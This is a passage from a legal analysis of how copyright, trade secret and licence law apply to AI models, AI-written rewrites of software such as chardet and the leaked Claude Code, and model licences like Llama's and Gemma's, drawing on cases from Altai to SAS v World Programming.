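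In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court rejected Getty's claim that the model was an infringing copy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the court found the weights did not store Getty's pictures. The court found limited trade mark infringement because Getty's watermarks appeared in some generated images. It did not settle whether training a model in the United Kingdom on protected works would infringe copyright. The High Court and the Munich Regional Court both ruled at first instance, so higher courts could disagree.

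The two rulings may be easier to reconcile than Norton Rose Fulbright thinks. It regards them as sharply opposed, but GEMA could point to particular texts that the model reproduced. A court could hold that a model contains the works it reproduces on request and no others. The watermarks are a problem for the London reasoning, however, because Stable Diffusion could evidently reproduce them well enough for a court to find trade mark infringement, even though its weights were only statistical parameters.

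### From an exact copy to a model trained from scratch

The derivative-work test is not needed for an exact copy of a model, because copying the weights is plain reproduction if copyright protects them at all, which is doubtful. Any lyrics or other texts that the model has memorised come with the weights. On the Munich court's reasoning, a company that downloads such a model and runs it on a German server makes a new copy of the lyrics. GEMA could object even if the developer had given everyone permission to use the weights. The songwriters might therefore have a stronger copyright claim over the copied model than the developer has.

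Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy would be a derivative work if the weights were protected. Some developers distribute only an adapter, a small file of additional numbers that works only when loaded with the original model. An adapter on its own is much like the Game Genie. It depends entirely on the original but contains none of its weights, so under *Rimini* that dependence would not make it a derivative work. A licence can still define derivatives more broadly than the statute does and bind those who accept it.

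A student trained on a teacher's outputs gets only text from the teacher. If the student started from the weights of another published model, it may be a derivative of that model. The rebuilder copies the teacher's answers while collecting them, and the student may memorise some.

Under the Munich reasoning, a court would prompt the student with simple questions and compare its answers with protected texts. If the teacher had output "Männer" often enough for the student to memorise it, the student would contain the lyrics, and GEMA could have a claim against the student's developer, even if that developer had never seen the original song. The teacher's developer would need to find protected writing of its own in the student, such as a long set of instructions that its staff had written and the teacher had repeated, because it mostly doesn't own the teacher's ordinary answers. Even a successful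 claim would cover only the memorised passages, not the student's abilities. Complying could still be expensive because, according to the Munich judgment, researchers have no complete method for preventing a model from producing memorised text.

The London reasoning would give the teacher's developer a weaker claim. If a model trained directly on photographs does not contain them, it is hard to see how a student model could contain a teacher whose weights were not used to train it.

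The developer's remaining argument is nonliteral copying, since a student may pick up the teacher's tone, way of organising an explanation, or pattern of refusing certain requests. The *Duke Nukem* case is the most useful precedent, because the extra levels infringed without containing the game's art. But those levels continued a story that people had written, whereas a general way of answering questions is closer to a method or a style, which a court would probably filter out. The argument would be stronger if the student reproduced a distinctive fictional character that the developer's staff had written in detail.

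A model trained from scratch on its own data copies no expression from the earlier model, even if its developers followed a published description of how the earlier one worked. Copyright may protect any published training code they reuse, but that protection does not cover what the new model can do. The two models may still recite the same lyrics because both learned from the same websites, much as the microcode in *NEC v. Intel* was similar because of shared hardware demands. GEMA might have a claim against both developers, but the overlap would give neither developer a copyright claim against the other.

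## chardet and Claude Code: programs rewritten by AI in days

Altai needed eight programmers and about six months to clean up one component of its scheduler. In 2026, developers working alone were using AI models to rewrite whole programs in days. The first prominent dispute over such a rewrite concerned a small piece of free software called chardet.

chardet is a library, a ready-made component for other programs. It guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can read the text correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006, having translated Mozilla's detection code into Python. He used the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence. Anyone may change the library, but anyone who distributes a changed version must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012.

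The licence helped keep chardet out of Python's standard library, which comes with the language. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but that he couldn't because chardet was based on LGPL code (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

Blanchard released version 7.0.0 on March 2 or 3, 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written the code, and Blanchard put it under the MIT licence, which has no copyleft rule. He kept the old name and interface, so existing programs could switch without changes. On March 4 Pilgrim reappeared and wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had had "ample exposure" to the original code and using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

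### The evidence on chardet

*Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes Blanchard's reply at length. He admitted that he had maintained the old code for over a decade and that nothing had kept people who knew it from working on the new version. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code is not a derivative work, and that he could show directly that the new version was not one.

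He first wrote a design document setting out the requirements and architecture. He then started Claude in an empty repository (a project folder) without access to the old source, told it not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed and tested each part. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the whole job took roughly five days. JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code, measured at most 1.29% similarity between the new code and the previous release, and 0.64% between the new code and version 1.1. Other releases were mostly 80% to 93% similar to each other.

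Those higher scores show that JPlag does detect shared code in this library, so the low ones are good evidence that Claude copied few lines, if any. They are weaker evidence about whether it copied the structure. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, yet most people would call it derived from the original. Copyright law counts translations as derivative works, and chardet itself began as a translation.

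There is some evidence that version 7.0.0 is not a disguised translation of the old program. According to the release notes, which a reader cited below Corbet's article, it was 30 times faster and raised accuracy on the project's own tests from 88.2% to 98.1%. Claude would be unlikely to get those gains by translating the old program step by step.

The repository was slightly less isolated than Blanchard's description suggests. Willison found in the published plan that Claude had looked at one old file, metadata/charsets.py, which lists character sets and their properties. Most of that is factual information that copyright doesn't protect, so the file probably matters little to the result. But Claude's use of the file shows that an empty folder and an instruction are not enough to keep a model away from the original code.

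Blanchard's familiarity with the code is a bigger departure from the traditional procedure. Phoenix would have put him on the team that read IBM's listing. Instead, he specified the architecture and reviewed the output, so his memory of the old code could influence the new code at both stages. But exposure alone doesn't make a rewrite infringing, as Altai's success with OSCAR 3.5 showed. To prove infringement, Pilgrim would have to identify something protected in version 7.0.0.

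Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, commented that nobody had done so, and that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker says this is probably right. She thinks the name may have been a mistake, because Blanchard called the code independent but released it as the next version of chardet. That could raise a trademark question, but it doesn't affect whether he copied the code.

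Blanchard has kept a permissive licence, and apparently no one has sued. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, said he was leading a long analysis of the case and would publish the results. In the meantime, he advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

### Malus: a clean room with two models

Malus, a paid service, provides the separation Blanchard lacked. One model reads a program and writes a specification, and a second model writes new code from the specification alone. Security entrepreneur Dylan Ayrey and software architect Mike Nolan announced Malus at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, according to Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026).

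In their talk *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, Ayrey and Nolan (2026) demonstrated the method on left-pad, a JavaScript library of only a few lines. They pasted the code into one ChatGPT session, asked for a specification, and pasted that into a fresh session. The specification was longer than the library, so it may have carried over the original's structure. They had also used an AI tool to reword Selden's bookkeeping manual, the book from *Baker v. Selden*, and put the new version on sale on Amazon. This took about ten minutes, most of which they spent discussing the cover.

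Malus is a satirical site that promises "liberation from open source license obligations", and Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, needed a moment to confirm that it was a joke. But 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that it is also a registered company that earns money by producing the clones it advertises. *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* relays an account of a livestreamer who used it successfully on some simple JavaScript libraries, which is little evidence of how it would perform on large programs.

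### When the writing model has already read the original

The site also claims that its AI systems have never seen the original source code. This is hard to believe of a model trained on large amounts of public code. Corbet is certain that Claude's training data included earlier versions of chardet, and Willison thinks it very likely, though neither can confirm it. If they are right, Claude had been trained on the library before Blanchard started his empty repository, and a second session of the same model would have had the same exposure.

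For a copyright owner, this looks like access. A human programmer who read a library years ago will have forgotten most of the text, but a model may be able to reproduce parts of it word for word, as OpenAI's models did with song lyrics in the Munich case. Telling the model to avoid LGPL code doesn't remove anything from its weights. In *Recreating Adobe*, the law scholar Guadamuz (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 about this, and it answered that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but there is no obvious reason to expect that it could tell.

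On the other hand, training on a program doesn't mean that a model has stored it, and any experienced programmer has read a lot of public code too. Meeker notes that no open-source rewrite can completely shield its developers from the original, and she sees the AI as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the new code. It is also unclear whether a court would attribute the model's exposure to a user who had never seen the library. One could test whether the model has stored the code by asking for the library's source without supplying any of it. If the model reproduced long passages, the claim of independence would be hard to maintain.

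Even if training counts as access, the rewriter could still win, as Altai did, if a comparison showed that the two programs were different enough. But an AI clean room would then be less useful than Phoenix's, whose memos could prove independence without such a comparison.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI clean room as of early December 2026. The British patent attorneys Marks & Clerk say the courts have not fully settled what effect the second model's training has.

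Some maintainers have tried to use licences to settle whether an AI rewrite is a derivative work. *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* proposes the Ship of Theseus licence, which defines functionally equivalent software made with AI from a program's code, documentation or behaviour as a derivative work, even if it shares no code. The licence could at most bind people who accept it, and someone who only reads public documentation may never need to accept it.

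### The Claude Code leak

Weeks after the chardet dispute began, Anthropic faced a rewrite of Claude Code. On March 30, 2026, it published version 2.1.88 of the program with a file that let anyone unscramble the source code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and posted the unscrambled code, which had more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic confirmed the leak and withdrew the package, but by then GitHub users had made over 40,000 copies.

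The leak did not include any model's weights. Claude Code is the program around the model. It assembles the instructions and context that the model receives, runs tools for it, and feeds the results back.

Anthropic responded with a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright owner complains, without waiting for a court. Ars Technica reports that the notice, which arrived late on March 31, named one repository and nearly 100 copies. GitHub disabled the whole network of 8,100 repositories because the notice alleged that most of the copies infringed to the same extent. Press accounts often give 8,100 as the number of notices by mistake. Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had itself made public. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*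 (Jenkins, 2026) recounts that Anthropic narrowed the request within hours to one repository and 96 copies.

Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program's core from TypeScript into Python overnight. heise's *Claude Code Leak* presents this as a reaction to the takedowns, while Jenkins writes that developers were worried about the response they expected from Anthropic. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, which became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history.

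Jin called it a clean-room rewrite, but nobody kept the reading and the writing apart. *claw-code*, the project's own description, describes a single session that went from reading the original's structure to producing working Python. It also says the rewrite captures the original's "architectural patterns", to which a court would probably apply the filtration test from *Altai*. Jin described the first version as a basic foundation, so it was smaller than some reports implied.

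Anthropic might also have a trade secret claim, because the federal statute can apply when someone uses a secret they know was disclosed by mistake. But Anthropic would have to persuade a court that the code was still secret with 40,000 copies in circulation.

Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote on April 30. By July it was almost entirely in a third language, Rust, according to a later copy of *Claw Code*. Each translation makes literal copying harder to find but doesn't remove any protected structure that was carried over. Anthropic still controls its models, which are more valuable than the program around them and far more expensive to rebuild. Claw-Code needs a model to do anything, and Anthropic can refuse it access to its own.

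### Can anyone own code that an AI wrote?

Anthropic's copyright claim has its own problem, because US copyright requires a human author and Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused protection for a picture that Thaler said his AI system had made alone, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Programmers who direct and correct a model have a stronger claim than Thaler did. The Copyright Office looks at whether the person or the system determined the expressive elements, so some parts of a program could be protected and others not.

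The same rule affects people who rewrite programs. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require users to keep a copyright notice, so he has little to lose if nobody owns the code. A company that rewrites a copyleft library to sell it as a closed product has more to lose, because it might be unable to stop competitors from copying any code that leaks.

Jenkins suggests that Claw-Code's probable lack of originality makes it a derivative work. Whether a program is original and whether it is derivative seem to be separate questions. A program that nobody can own may still infringe if it contains someone else's protected expression, and it doesn't infringe merely because a machine wrote it.

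### Games and office software

By October 2026 hobbyists were also using AI to take apart commercial programs. In matching decompilation, they write source code that compiles into a file identical, byte for byte, to the published game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because they can check each attempt automatically and keep trying for hours. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable 2009 *Call of Duty* from the finished program. Many of the other successes depended on five or six years of work by volunteers, which AI then completed.

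On October 15 decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced that it was closing. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, said AI had broken the community (Koebler 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). People were taking unfinished human projects, completing them with AI and releasing barely working versions.

Checking for a perfect match with a game's object code makes decompilation easy for AI, but also legally risky, because a perfect match reproduces protected code. The court in *Sega* excused disassembly for study, but did not say that people may publish a reconstruction of the whole program.

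Brandon Thomas's ArtCraft is closer to a traditional clean room. Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop, and says he worked from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave. Anthropic released the model on September 22, and Guadamuz was writing about the finished suite by October 9. Harper (2026) reports in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* that Thomas moved on to programs like Microsoft Office days later. Nolan, co-founder of Malus, told Koebler that software engineers now talk about subscription software as a dying business.

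Adobe can still stop people from copying its code, so Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* goes too far in calling this the end of copyright for all software. But copying the code is no longer the only easy way to get its functions. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project has verified the clean-room claim or established how much Claude wrote. If the claim is true, Thomas may have a stronger copyright defence than Blanchard, because Adobe doesn't publish its source code and Claude is less likely to have trained on it. Adobe might still have a contract claim if Thomas accepted its licence terms to study the programs.

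## SAS v. World Programming: licence terms against a working clone

The American company SAS Institute sells the SAS System, a large set of statistical software. Its customers write their own short programs, or scripts, in a language that SAS created, and a customer with years of scripts cannot easily switch to a product that doesn't run them. World Programming Limited, a British software company, set out to sell a rival product, WPS, that would run them. To build it, the company used copies of a cheap student version of the SAS System, after clicking "Yes" to the licence terms.

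According to the English appeal judgment in *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (Lewison, 2013), World Programming's programmers built WPS, their clone of the SAS System, by reading SAS's manuals and writing code that did what the manuals described. They then wrote their own manuals. SAS's manuals explained in great detail what the SAS System did, but almost nothing about how it did it. For details the manuals left out, the programmers used the student version, the Learning Edition. The company bought twelve copies between 2003 and 2009. The programmers ran the same scripts through both programs, compared the results, and changed WPS to match SAS's output more closely. They never had SAS's source code and did not decompile the object code. An expert who compared parts of the two programs' code found them very different.

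The licence prohibited customers from reverse engineering the software and allowed them to use it for "non-production purposes only". SAS sued in England in September 2009 and in North Carolina in January 2010, over the same licence and much the same conduct. SAS won $79 million in the American suit, while the English suit won it a finding about parts of a manual.

### Europe: a right to observe and test

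The English High Court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the Software Directive, the EU's law on copyright in computer programs. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the Court of Justice held that copyright under the Directive covers source code and object code, but not a program's functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functions would let companies monopolise ideas and would hold back technical progress. A rival could still infringe if it obtained the source code that handled the language or file format and used it to write something similar. The court left open whether the SAS language might qualify for ordinary copyright as a work in its own right.

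The court then considered the licence. Under the directive, anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions, to work out the ideas behind it. They must do this while performing acts that the licence allows, such as loading and running the program, and must not infringe its copyright. Any contract term that removes this right is void.

SAS argued in the English courts that its licence did not allow anyone to run the Learning Edition to develop a commercial product. Lewison answered that the directive distinguishes an act from its purpose. World Programming was entitled to run the program for some purposes, so it could also run it to study how it worked, whatever the licence said about purpose. SAS also argued that only the employee who clicked "Yes" had a licence. Lewison held that the customer was the company, which had paid for the copies. He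 would have resolved any doubt against SAS, because buyers could not negotiate its terms.

SAS did win on the part of World Programming's manual that repeated the language of SAS's manuals. The rest was lawful even though it described the same functions. Lewison borrowed a comparison from an earlier case to a cook who recreates a competitor's pudding by trial and error and writes down the recipe. The cook's recipe does not infringe copyright in the competitor's. World Programming withdrew its manual and planned to rewrite it from scratch.

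The European rule lets people build a clone by watching the original, but only if they have the right to use a copy. Most users of commercial language models send questions to a program on another company's server and never receive a copy, so the rule may not protect them. The conditions for decompiling a program are stricter. Decompiling must be indispensable for making another program work with existing ones, and the person doing it may not use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression.

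### The American copyright claims

In North Carolina, the trial judge rejected SAS's claim that WPS infringed the copyright in the SAS System. SAS appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, but by then it sought only an injunction on that claim. *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (Wilkinson, 2017) held that SAS would not get an injunction even if it won on copyright. That made the copyright dispute moot, so the court vacated the trial judge's ruling on it. In July 2018 SAS filed a new copyright suit in Texas.

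SAS's remaining claim there was that WPS copied its "Input Formats", the vocabulary and syntax that users type, and its "Output Designs", the results users get from applying those commands to their data. The claim did not concern SAS's code. World Programming responded with evidence for the filtration step of the *Altai* test, which removes unprotected material. The evidence was that many of the formats were the same, or nearly the same, in an early version of SAS that had entered the public domain, that the SAS language was open for anyone to use, and that much of the rest consisted of facts, mathematics, and conventional tables and graphs.

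The trial judge held a special hearing and asked SAS to identify what was left. SAS continued to argue that its system was creative, and its expert filtered out nothing. The judge excluded the expert's report and dismissed the case.

In the Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), two of three judges upheld the dismissal. They held that registering a copyright creates only a presumption. Once a defendant presents persuasive evidence that the copied elements are unprotected, the owner has to specify which ones are protected and prove it. Judge Newman dissented, calling the ruling a "far-reaching change", according to IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023).

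The decision is narrower than the European one, because SAS lost by failing to do the filtering. An owner who could identify an original report layout that appeared in no earlier public version might still succeed. Altair, the software company that by then owned World Programming, said in *US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lawsuit* that it had successfully defended every SAS copyright claim since 2009, but the English finding on the manual went against World Programming.

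### What SAS won with its licence

World Programming disputed neither the validity of the licence as a contract nor the facts of its own conduct. It argued that "reverse engineer" meant recovering the source code, which it had not done. The Fourth Circuit consulted dictionaries, which define the term as examining a product to find out how it works, typically to make something similar. The narrower meaning would also have made the ban on reverse engineering redundant, since the same clause separately banned decompiling. The court interpreted "non-production purposes" to exclude creating commercial goods, and concluded that World Programming had broken both terms.

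The clause made an exception where "applicable laws specifically prohibit such restriction". European law did prohibit the restriction, but the parties had chosen North Carolina law, which had no equivalent rule. Wilkinson refused to let the English judgment override that choice.

In 2015 a jury set the damages at $26,376,635. It also found that World Programming had obtained the software by fraud and had violated North Carolina's statute on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The statute triples damages, which brought the total to $79,129,905. The original sum was for profits SAS lost when American customers switched to WPS. SAS's expert put the losses up to the trial at about $13.5 million, and the rest was for later years. SAS thus recovered profits lost to competition that its copyright claims had not stopped. The Fourth Circuit considered lost profits a likely result of breaching such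 terms.

SAS also wanted an injunction against selling WPS in the United States. The Fourth Circuit refused in 2017 because the jury had already compensated SAS for future losses, an injunction would probably ruin World Programming, which had only one product, and existing customers would have to spend time and money replacing their software.

World Programming then resisted paying. In *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, Cockerill (2018) refused to enforce the American judgment in England because the fraud claim depended on licence terms that the English courts had already held void, and because enforcement would have undermined the directive's policy against monopolising ideas. The English court also ruled that World Programming could recover two-thirds of anything it paid towards the judgment. It ordered SAS not to pursue some of its collection efforts in America, warning that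 SAS's directors and employees could go to prison if they disobeyed. According to the UK Supreme Court's *World Programming Ltd (Respondent/Cross-Appellant) v SAS Institute Inc (Appellant/Cross-Respondent)*, the Court of Appeal later granted a narrower order covering only assets deemed to be in the United Kingdom.

By early 2019 SAS had collected about $6 million. The North Carolina judge calculated that at this pace World Programming would need 36 years to pay. She barred it from licensing WPS to new customers for use in the United States until it had paid in full, but let existing customers keep their software. Wilkinson (2020), in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, upheld the order because the company had tried to evade the judgment. SAS announced that the US Supreme Court had declined to hear World Programming's challenge.

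Altair announced in December 2021 that it had bought World Programming (Altair, 2021). It then paid the judgment in full, and the court lifted the ban on March 3, 2022, according to Altair (2022). The clone is now called Altair SLC, and Altair's *High Performance Alternative SAS Language Environment* says it runs existing SAS programs without modification.

WPS never left the market. World Programming could not take on new American customers for about three years, but that ban was meant to collect a debt and ended when Altair paid. The licence made World Programming's way of building the clone very expensive, but it did not give SAS a right to have the clone withdrawn.

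### When copyright law displaces a contract

The Fourth Circuit enforced SAS's terms without discussing preemption, which can defeat a state contract claim in two ways. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights over the kinds of work that copyright covers if those rights are equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as the right to copy. To decide whether they are equivalent, courts usually ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A court may also find conflict preemption, based on the Constitution's rule that federal law is supreme, if a state claim would obstruct a federal law's purposes.

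*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* is the leading case for enforcing the contract. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on discs cheaply to consumers, under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a consumer copy and offered the listings online for less than ProCD charged. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but still enforced the licence. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract generally affects only the people who made it. He did not say that every contract would survive preemption.

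The Federal Circuit extended this reasoning to reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Bowers sold an add-on for a computer-aided design program, with a licence in the packaging that banned reverse engineering. A competitor, Baystate, bought the add-on, studied it and put similar features into its own product. The court upheld contract damages of about $3.8 million. The majority accepted that copyright law might allow reverse engineering as fair use, but held that people may give up that freedom by contract. Judge Dyk disagreed. He accepted that people could freely negotiate such a promise, but thought a seller should not be able to abolish fair use for every buyer by printing terms on the package.

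Two years later, the Eighth Circuit followed *Bowers* in *Davidson v. Jung*. Volunteers had written bnetd, a free substitute for Battle.net, the game company Blizzard's service for online play. They had accepted terms that banned reverse engineering, and the court enforced the ban. It also found that they had violated a federal law against bypassing technical protections, because bnetd got around the secret exchange that Blizzard's games and servers used to verify each other. The claim under that law did not depend on a contract, so a company could bring it against someone who had never accepted its terms.

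*ML Genius v. Google*, the Second Circuit's 2022 ruling on song lyrics, went the other way. The lyrics website Genius prohibited commercial copying in its terms. To catch copiers, it arranged straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. The court still ruled against Genius. It held that a promise not to copy would give Genius essentially the same right that copyright gives an owner, even though the promise was part of an agreement. The same court had allowed a contract claim in 2012, but there the defendant had allegedly promised to pay for an idea, which copyright does not require. The *Genius* ruling is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

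Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, relied on conflict preemption in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data, contrary to X's terms. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X could not use state law to control copying of the posts. Otherwise X could block copying that fair use permitted, or charge for material that nobody owned, and so run a private copyright system alongside the one Congress had enacted. He dismissed X's claims about access to its servers because X had not plausibly alleged any damage to them.

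The courts disagree about whether agreement alone makes a contract claim different from a copyright claim, but the facts also explain some of the difference in results. SAS, Bowers and Blizzard had made the software, and their terms restricted people from studying it. Genius and X wanted to prevent the copying of text that other people had written. *ProCD* is closer to the Genius and X cases, since ProCD did not own the telephone listings either, and the Second Circuit might well have decided it the other way.

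SAS's ban on reverse engineering would probably survive section 301 even in the Second Circuit. Copyright gives an owner no right to stop people from watching what a program does, so a promise not to watch isn't equivalent to any right in the Copyright Act. Conflict preemption is the more serious threat, because copyright law leaves a program's functions free for anyone to use, and a standard licence can take that freedom away from every customer. Dyk's dissent and Alsup's ruling support this objection, but neither binds other courts.

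### People who never accepted the terms

Zeidenberg, Baystate, the bnetd volunteers and World Programming had all accepted the terms that the courts enforced against them. In *ProCD*, Easterbrook gave the example of someone who finds a copy of the disc in the street. The licence would not bind the finder, but copyright would still limit what they could do with the program.

A company that built a SAS clone using only SAS's manuals and its own customers' scripts would be in a similar position, as long as it had accepted no terms to get the manuals. SAS could not sue it for breach of contract, and SAS's copyright claims against WPS itself failed in both England and Texas. The work would probably take longer, since World Programming had used the Learning Edition to settle details that the manuals left out. At trial, SAS called a computer scientist to testify about whether and when World Programming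 could have developed WPS without the Learning Edition.

An outsider who persuades a customer to break a contract may be liable for interfering with it. SAS brought such a claim against World Programming, and the judge rejected it before trial. The claim requires someone to have broken a contract, so it would not help SAS against a rival that worked only from material it was free to use.

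## Llama, Gemma and RAIL: model licences that claim imitations

SAS's licence restricted what customers did with the SAS System, but it gave SAS no control over how people used WPS. Some AI developers have tried to close that gap by publishing their weights under licences that also apply to new models trained on the original model's outputs.

An early example is CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people use a model free of charge but forbid a list of purposes. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covers the Gemma models before Gemma 4, work similarly. Both companies list the forbidden purposes in separate policies, Google in its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* and Meta in its Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces.

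| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma before Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some forbidden uses | Medical advice; false information meant to harm people | Malware; practising law or medicine without a licence | Dangerous, illegal or malicious activities |
| What a distributor must pass on | The licence, and the forbidden uses as an enforceable term of its own agreements | The licence and a copyright notice | The terms, a notice, and the forbidden uses as an enforceable term of its own agreements |
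| A model trained on the original's outputs | Counts as a derivative | Must have a name that begins with "Llama" | Counts as a derivative |

Google's definition of a derivative is almost the same as the one in OpenRAIL-M. It covers modified versions of Gemma and works based on it. It also covers any model "created by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output" of Gemma in order to make the new model perform similarly. Google's examples are distillation and training on synthetic data (text that a model generated).

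A developer who trains an imitation on 100,000 answers written by Gemma must therefore pass on Google's use restrictions when distributing the imitation, even though it contains none of Gemma's weights. Offering it as an online service counts as distribution. If Google terminates the agreement over a breach, the developer must delete both the imitation and Gemma. The answers themselves carry no such duties, because Google claims no rights in them and excludes them from its definition of "Model Derivatives".

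Meta's 2023 *Llama 2 Community License* was stricter and prohibited using Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and introduced the naming rule, which is also in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. By contrast, Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium prohibits using the model's outputs to create or improve any other foundational generative model.

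Several newer models come without these terms. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't list forbidden uses or mention models trained on outputs. Google said in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers would no longer have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". However, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover its medical models, contain the same broad definition of derivatives as the older Gemma terms.

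Meta has been less consistent. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a year of both open and proprietary releases. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta later released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Using Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer to write malware may be a crime, but it doesn't breach the model's licence.

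### Conditions and promises

For models that still have restrictive terms, the developer's remedy depends on whether the broken term is a condition or a promise (a "covenant" in legal terms). A condition limits the copyright permission itself, so anyone who copies the work while breaking the condition infringes copyright. Breaking a promise leaves the permission in place, so the developer has only a contract claim against whoever made the promise.

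*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading case on conditions in open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that released free model railway software under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, copyright notices or description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated these requirements as promises, but the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them.

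Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit limited what a copyright owner can turn into a licence condition. MDY sold Glider, a program that played Blizzard's game World of Warcraft while the player was away, and Blizzard's terms prohibited such bots. The court held that players who used Glider broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had too little to do with a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and adapting the work. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

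Under Google's terms, disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where federal judges have to follow *MDY*. If Gemma's weights are protected by copyright, the duty to pass on the terms is probably a condition, because Google permits distribution "if you meet all of the following conditions" and distribution is one of a copyright owner's rights. The bans on certain uses look more like promises, because writing a fraudulent email with Gemma involves no more copying than writing an honest one.

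The clause on imitations is probably a promise too, even if copyright protects the weights. A developer who distributes a distilled model isn't distributing any part of Gemma unless the new model incorporates protected expression, which *Rimini* requires of a derivative work. Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama's outputs is probably a promise for the same reason.

### Are weights protected?

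Suppose Ana accepts Google's terms, downloads Gemma 3 and uploads it elsewhere without the terms, and Ben downloads her copy. If the weights are protected, Ben needs Google's permission to copy or distribute them, which Google gives only on its conditions. If they are not, he needs no permission, and Google could sue Ana, who broke her promise, but not Ben. Under Google's terms, anyone who uses Gemma agrees to them, wherever they got it, but most courts require reasonable notice before they hold someone to terms.

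The best argument for protection is that Ben copied the whole file, whereas in most cases about unprotected functions the defendant copied an interface and wrote the rest. Henderson and Lemley still reject the comparison between weights and object code, because no programmer wrote the weights.

People do shape the weights, however. Researchers have trained models to take particular political viewpoints and have edited some behaviours directly. Henderson and Lemley consider this control too indirect for copyright. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think that choosing training data controls the individual weights no more directly than a prompt controls the image. Direct edits affect only a small part of what a model does.

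A developer might instead call the model a compilation, since US copyright can protect an original selection of material. But developers mostly scrape what they can, filter it automatically and own little of it. Henderson and Lemley accept that deliberate, individual choices about what to include might count as an original selection. Even then, the selection would be hard to find in the finished model, where some training examples may have a large effect and others none.

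A more contrived option is for a developer to write some texts and train its model to memorise them, so that anyone who copied the model would also copy the texts. The Munich ruling on song lyrics would support a copyright claim on that basis in Germany. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers would make this claim, because authors are suing developers on the theory that models contain the authors' works.

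Meta asserted copyright over its original Llama model. It sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies, but gave up as the model spread and people contested the notices.

### The case against relying on contracts

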